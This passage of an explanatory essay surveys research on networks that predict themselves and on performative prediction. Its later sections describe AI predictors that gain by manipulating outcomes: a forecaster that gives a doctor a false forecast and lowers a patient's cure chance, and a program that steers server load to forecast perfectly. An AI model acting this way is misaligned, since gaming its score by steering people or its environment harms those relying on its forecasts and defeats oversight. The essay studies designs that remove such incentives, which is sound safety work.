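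Other research shows that training error can be badly misleading when a network can change the target it is trained to predict. Collapse occurs when a network represents different inputs in nearly the same way, which makes the representations easy to predict but useless. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), the accuracy of such a network rose at first and then fell, while the training error kept falling. A stop-gradient, which lets the error adjust the weights through the prediction but not through the target, prevented this. Accuracy stayed high, and the error levelled off instead of falling towards zero. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) similarly reports that networks trained to predict their own next internal state needed a stop-gradient to reach high accuracy on some tasks.

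A stop-gradient is weaker than a frozen copy because the prediction and the target may share weights, so improving the prediction can still change the target. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) describes a model of electrical brain recordings whose target came from a slowly updated copy of the part being trained. The copy received no error signal of its own, yet the representations of different inputs collapsed until their differences were about 10,000 times smaller than what they had in common. Penalties against collapse did not fix this. Replacing the target with codes from a frozen network did, but the researchers changed the error measure at the same time, so freezing may not fully explain the improvement. They recommend checking the representation itself for collapse, which may not show up in the training error.

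### Do self-modelling networks become easier for others to predict?

If self-modelling simplifies a network, that network should be easier for other networks to predict. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this with attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of an image more influence than others. Attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control that attention and understand other people's.

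Farrell and colleagues trained "sender" networks to classify images, some with an attention schema (an added part that predicts the network's own attention) and some without. They saved the senders' attention patterns and shuffled half of them. "Receiver" networks, again with or without a schema, then learned to distinguish real patterns from shuffled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

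| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The sender's schema mattered much more than the receiver's. The test also resembles the frozen-copy control in one way, because the receivers learned from saved patterns that could not change as the receivers learned.

But the two kinds of sender differed in more than self-prediction. A network with a schema also had a mask that set some of its attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues saved its patterns after applying the mask. Patterns with many zeros may be easier to tell from shuffled ones, whether or not the network had learned to predict itself. Farrell and colleagues found that networks with a schema were no better at learning a second image task, which counts against a general advantage in learning. To rule out the mask as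 the explanation, they would have needed to test senders with the mask but no prediction task.

In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned more for newly coloured pixels and less for pixels they both chose on the same turn. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema had become predictable to its partner. But the partner may have had more room, since a network that colours little is easy to avoid.

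### Networks that experiment on their own parts

A network can also learn about itself by switching off its own components and observing the effect. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built an artificial circuit with 24 components whose roles the experimenter knew but the learning program did not. The program switched off each component alone, as well as some pairs, and measured how much the circuit's output changed. It then predicted the effect of switching off pairs it had not tried.

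Over 30 runs, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the measured effects among the pairs before training, which gave an error of 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the correct data. The program learned to recognise redundant pairs, in which either component is enough on its own, but not pairs whose components work only together.

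The predictions also helped the program choose which pair of components to switch off to do the least damage. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, its choices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random choices. A simple rule that added up the effects of switching off each component alone averaged 0.29, which was not significantly worse than the program's score.

These experiments measure how well a program can predict a circuit's response to damage. They don't test whether learning to predict that response changes the circuit. The circuit was fixed and the predictor was a separate program, so the non-interference assumption held for what the predictor learned. In related experiments on image classifiers, Tomaszewski's program used its predictions to choose lasting repairs. Those repairs changed the network, but this was a content effect rather than a learning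 effect. On one set of images, accuracy after damage was about half a percentage point higher when repairs were chosen by prediction than when they were chosen by an equally long direct search. On another set, there was almost no difference.

### Language models trained to predict themselves

Large language models, which some theories of choice treat as self-predictors, provide evidence about much bigger networks. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four such models on records of the models' own answers and then measured the models' behaviour again. They focused on how much a model's tendency to affirm a behaviour depends on whether affirming it means answering "yes" or "no", because this dependence varies a great deal between models.

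The table compares each trained model's predictions with its behaviour before and after training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Change in behaviour | Correlation with new behaviour | Correlation with old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

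Behaviour changed in all four models, and the two correlations differ most where it changed most. Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, while Llama's fit the new behaviour better. Testing only against the old behaviour would therefore overestimate how well Qwen predicts its current behaviour and underestimate how well Llama does.

Premakumar and colleagues proposed that self-modelling networks simplify themselves because being easier to predict reduces their error. That can't be the cause here, because the correct answers in training were recorded numbers that stayed fixed as the model changed. The model's behaviour changed anyway, presumably because the weights that hold its self-description also produce its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest.

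Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether the models had become easier to predict from outside. On a test of whether demographic details sway a model's decisions, the correlation between Gemma's self-description and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But a forecast that averaged other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 may reflect self-knowledge. DeepSeek became less typical, so training does not always move behaviour in the same direction. When Llama learned to predict features of its individual replies instead, all of its gain on this test came from becoming more predictable.

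A model can also become easier to predict if its answers become less varied. *Looking Inward* (2024) corrects for this by discarding some test answers until they are as varied after training as before. A version of GPT-4o whose behaviour had changed still predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned to explain its own behaviour. Its behaviour drifted during training, but each kind of behaviour kept roughly the same share, so the model had not settled into a single trivial answer. The researchers then trained a second model, from the same starting weights, on the first model's new behaviour and explanations. They concluded from this control that the new behaviour was not simply easier for any outside model to learn.

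One way to deal with the drift is to keep retraining the network on its new behaviour, as the bank did with its new data, until its self-description matches the behaviour that results. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. Gemma came close to such a fixed point, but they give no guarantee that more rounds would bring the other models closer, and repeated corrections can make errors grow, as they did for the pollster.

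### How far do the results on small networks carry?

The learning effect seems to carry over to large networks, because behaviour changed in every language model that Blandfort and Pawar trained. The simplification may not carry over, since Premakumar and colleagues used small classifiers on easy tasks, and the post about their work says it is unclear whether the method scales to larger models or to agents.

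The reader who suggested that spare capacity explains the result expects that, if so, the effect will shrink on harder problems, because a network that needs all its capacity couldn't give much weight to self-modelling without losing accuracy. The failures of the smallest digit networks fit this explanation. The experiments on language models can't settle the question, because they measured answers instead of internal activity and gave the models no reward for becoming simpler.

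## Can a designer stop a predictor from influencing its target?

A network that predicts its own activity can reduce its error by becoming simpler, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can do better by making the world easier to predict. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is an informal story about this danger in a machine built only to predict. Suppose a woman often asks such a machine what she will do next, and does what it predicts whenever she can see how to. She becomes more predictable, and the machine's record improves. If its developers keep adjusting it to fit her behaviour, it may end up making predictions that are accurate mainly because she follows them.

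### Having effects and being chosen for them

A predictor can affect the world even if nobody selected it for its effects. When a language model learns to guess a hidden word in an old book, the word is already on the page, so no guess can change it. The model's later answers may have large effects, but its training didn't favour any answer because of its effects. By contrast, a program might select forecasts by their effects, by listing several, estimating how accurate each would be once people had reacted to it, and announcing the one it expects to be most accurate.

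*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never uses an early one to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later forecasts. But it could still have an incentive to influence its target, because a single forecast can make its own outcome more predictable.

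Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which selection by effects could arise even if no designer intends it:

- The predictor searches for the forecast with the best expected score, either by design or because it has learned to search.
- Developers or markets keep the predictors with the best records, whatever the reason for their success.
- A predictor trained only on historical data behaves differently once it can tell that its forecasts affect outcomes.
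- Developers build powerful predictors by some method other than today's small, error-reducing adjustments.

*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a prediction machine whose model of the world may include the machine without identifying it as itself. Selecting programs by their past accuracy would still favour those that influence what they predict, even if none of them represents itself. If a company runs a hundred forecasting programs and keeps the ten whose forecasts come true most often, it will tend to keep those whose forecasts lead people to make them come true.

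### Why rewarding accuracy can produce false forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Squared error is one such rule, where smaller errors are better scores.

Now suppose a critic forecasts whether a play will sell out, and a confident forecast attracts buyers. If she announces a probability p, the play sells out with probability q = 0.6 + p/4. Her expected squared error is

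(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far her forecast is from the true probability, and the second how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 81% | 80.25% | 0.0001 | 0.1585 | 0.1586 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

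Only a forecast of 80% is self-consistent, but, as with the biased coin, a false forecast (here 95%) scores best. The row for 81% shows why the incentive to misstate is so common. The penalty for a small misstatement is only its square, while the gain from a more predictable outcome is roughly proportional to the misstatement. At 81%, the gain is about 27 times the penalty.

Other strictly proper rules have the same weakness. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule there is some reaction to forecasts under which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. It also shows that if the reaction varies smoothly and at random, a forecast that gives every outcome some probability will almost never be both self-consistent and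 best-scoring.

With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as she likes to the probability that results from making it. But such rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a version of the squared-error rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.1 away from the resulting probabilities in straight-line distance.

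Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Repeated correction, the pollster's method, can remove the incentive to influence the target without a new rule. If the critic uses each result as her next forecast, she gets no credit for raising the figure, and her forecasts settle at 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this method also gives a predictor no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another.

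### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, not a reflective oracle. In a small random share of cases, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. In all other cases the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is therefore

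R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S(F, o) is a proper score for answer o when the true value turns out to be F. Only unread answers can earn anything, so the oracle scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions, but not on those that people read. The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5, but the training did not push the network towards it.

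When people ask for a warning, they may want a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answers will be self-negating. A forecast that a dam will fail if nobody acts is useful because people can then repair the dam.

The design also depends on how its operators behave after an erasure. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to test it even though they never saw the oracle's answer, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against. They must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring system also has to be safe from manipulation.

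The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the imagined world the machine uses for planning. This avoids wasting real answers, but the result is only as good as the machine's model of a world without its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking an AI system for a probability assuming its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If that assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer may seem valid, much as in the five-and-ten problem. A second copy of the system can check, without altering the answer, whether showing it to people would do harm.

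Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This limits what an answer can do, but an oracle choosing from a list of company names can still give a self-fulfilling stock tip. They therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

### Asking what would happen under each response

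A designer can ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, instead of hiding the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. In its example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and there are many infections if and only if they don't impose it. No single forecast is correct, but the pair "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

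This works if the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the infections. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, knowing the decision is not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, the listed responses must block every route from forecast to outcome for us to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

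The list of responses also has to be detailed enough. Hudson describes a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A prediction that he won't enjoy his lunch may lead him to order something cheap.

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive because the forecaster can influence which response people choose. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Suppose these are treatments A and B, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor chooses B and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The forecast for B is correct and nobody tests the false one for A, but the patient's chance of a cure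 falls from 50% to 25%.

According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best to her, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster. Having her sometimes choose at random among all the options would solve it, since any forecast might then be tested. But the doctor would occasionally have to give a treatment she believed to be harmful.

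### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. Suppose two forecasters advise the doctor, and each one's penalty is her own squared error minus the other's. The doctor uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment.

If both forecasters announce 20% for A, the doctor chooses B and both penalties are zero. Either forecaster could do better by announcing the true 50%. The doctor would then choose A, and the honest forecaster's expected error would be 0.25, which is 0.09 lower than the other's 0.34. Steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment doesn't help either forecaster, because it reduces both errors equally.

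Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker chooses the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest. Among rules that treat all options, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Hudson infers that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. They also don't guarantee accurate forecasts for options the decision-maker doesn't choose. In theory, she could fix the second problem by always choosing an option that the predictors disagree about. But real predictors make small errors, so they would disagree about almost everything, and her choice would have little to do with her preferences.

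Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing which action was chosen. Ordinary models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Models trained against a rival improved on both measures. In one version, the rivals were the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so their forecasts differed. This version was the fastest at removing manipulation that a model had already learned. That is some evidence that the method works even when the models disagree, though only in a toy setting.

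### Charging only for the misstatement

Boeken and colleagues offer another solution. The critic gained by overstating her forecast because her score also rewarded her for a more predictable outcome. They propose removing that reward by estimating how unpredictable the outcomes were. If n performances follow the same forecast p, and a share r of them sell out, her penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

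On average this equals (p − q)², the first term of her expected error. Her average loss is then 0.0127 if she forecasts 95% and zero if she forecasts 80%, so she does best by announcing 80%.

The method requires at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, all under the same forecast, which is possible for a theatre but not for a presidential election. The method also requires that a correct forecast exist, and it doesn't penalise false forecasts about responses that nobody chose. It doesn't help choose between forecasts of 10% and 90% for the bank whose depositors copy one another, since both have an average penalty of zero.

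### Training only on events already fixed

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes Scientist AI, a design in which developers train a predictor on a fixed set of data. They may not reward or select versions of the predictor for what happens after deployment, and they can use only the fixed data to choose among saved versions. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but a separate program decides which answers to release. If several answers would be self-consistent, that program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no answer would be self-consistent, it can pick one that comes close.

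This moves the choice between the bank's two forecasts out of the predictor and into rules that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. A deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds before letting the agent install it.

Past data give a predictor no reward for influence, but they don't settle how it will behave when its answers matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore derives a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

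P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. Both claims are plausible, but the case for a low limit depends on them. The limit also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting.

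Developers can also reopen the feedback loop between training runs. The design lets them add later observations to a new predictor's training data, including events that an earlier predictor influenced. It forbids choosing predictors based on their results in use, but a company under commercial pressure may find that rule hard to keep.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the stricter limit of training a predictor only on old data and having it predict only up to the present. Their aim is different: they want to keep the predictor from imitating dangerous AI systems that may exist later. They warn that this limit would rule out many useful questions and much of the available data.

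### Computing and learning still have effects

Hiding a forecast or asking for conditional forecasts addresses only the content effect, and hiding a forecast from other people may not prevent even that. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* notes that the unspoken belief "I'm confident" can make a person more confident. A system that acts on its own forecasts can similarly influence what it predicts, even if nobody else sees the forecasts.

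The running effect remains even if nothing acts on the forecast. On the server that forecasts its own load, a counterfactual oracle would learn to answer 70, which includes the program's own 10 units. The program might even steer the load by varying how much it computes. Suppose the users' load varies between 55 and 65 units, and the program can observe it and use 10 to 20 units itself. By using more when the users need less, it can hold the total at 75 and forecast it perfectly, although nobody reads the forecast. A designer could prevent this steering by giving the program a fixed amount of computing or moving it to another machine.

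Joint scoring removes the reward for steadying the load, since a steady load helps every predictor equally. But if only one predictor knows how much computing it will do, it could gain by making the load erratic, because its rivals would then forecast badly. Hudson assumes that the predictors share the same knowledge, which rules this case out, but a real predictor may well know more about its own computing than its rivals do.

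Fixed data do not remove the learning effect either. Blandfort and Pawar's language models learned from fixed records, and their behaviour still changed.
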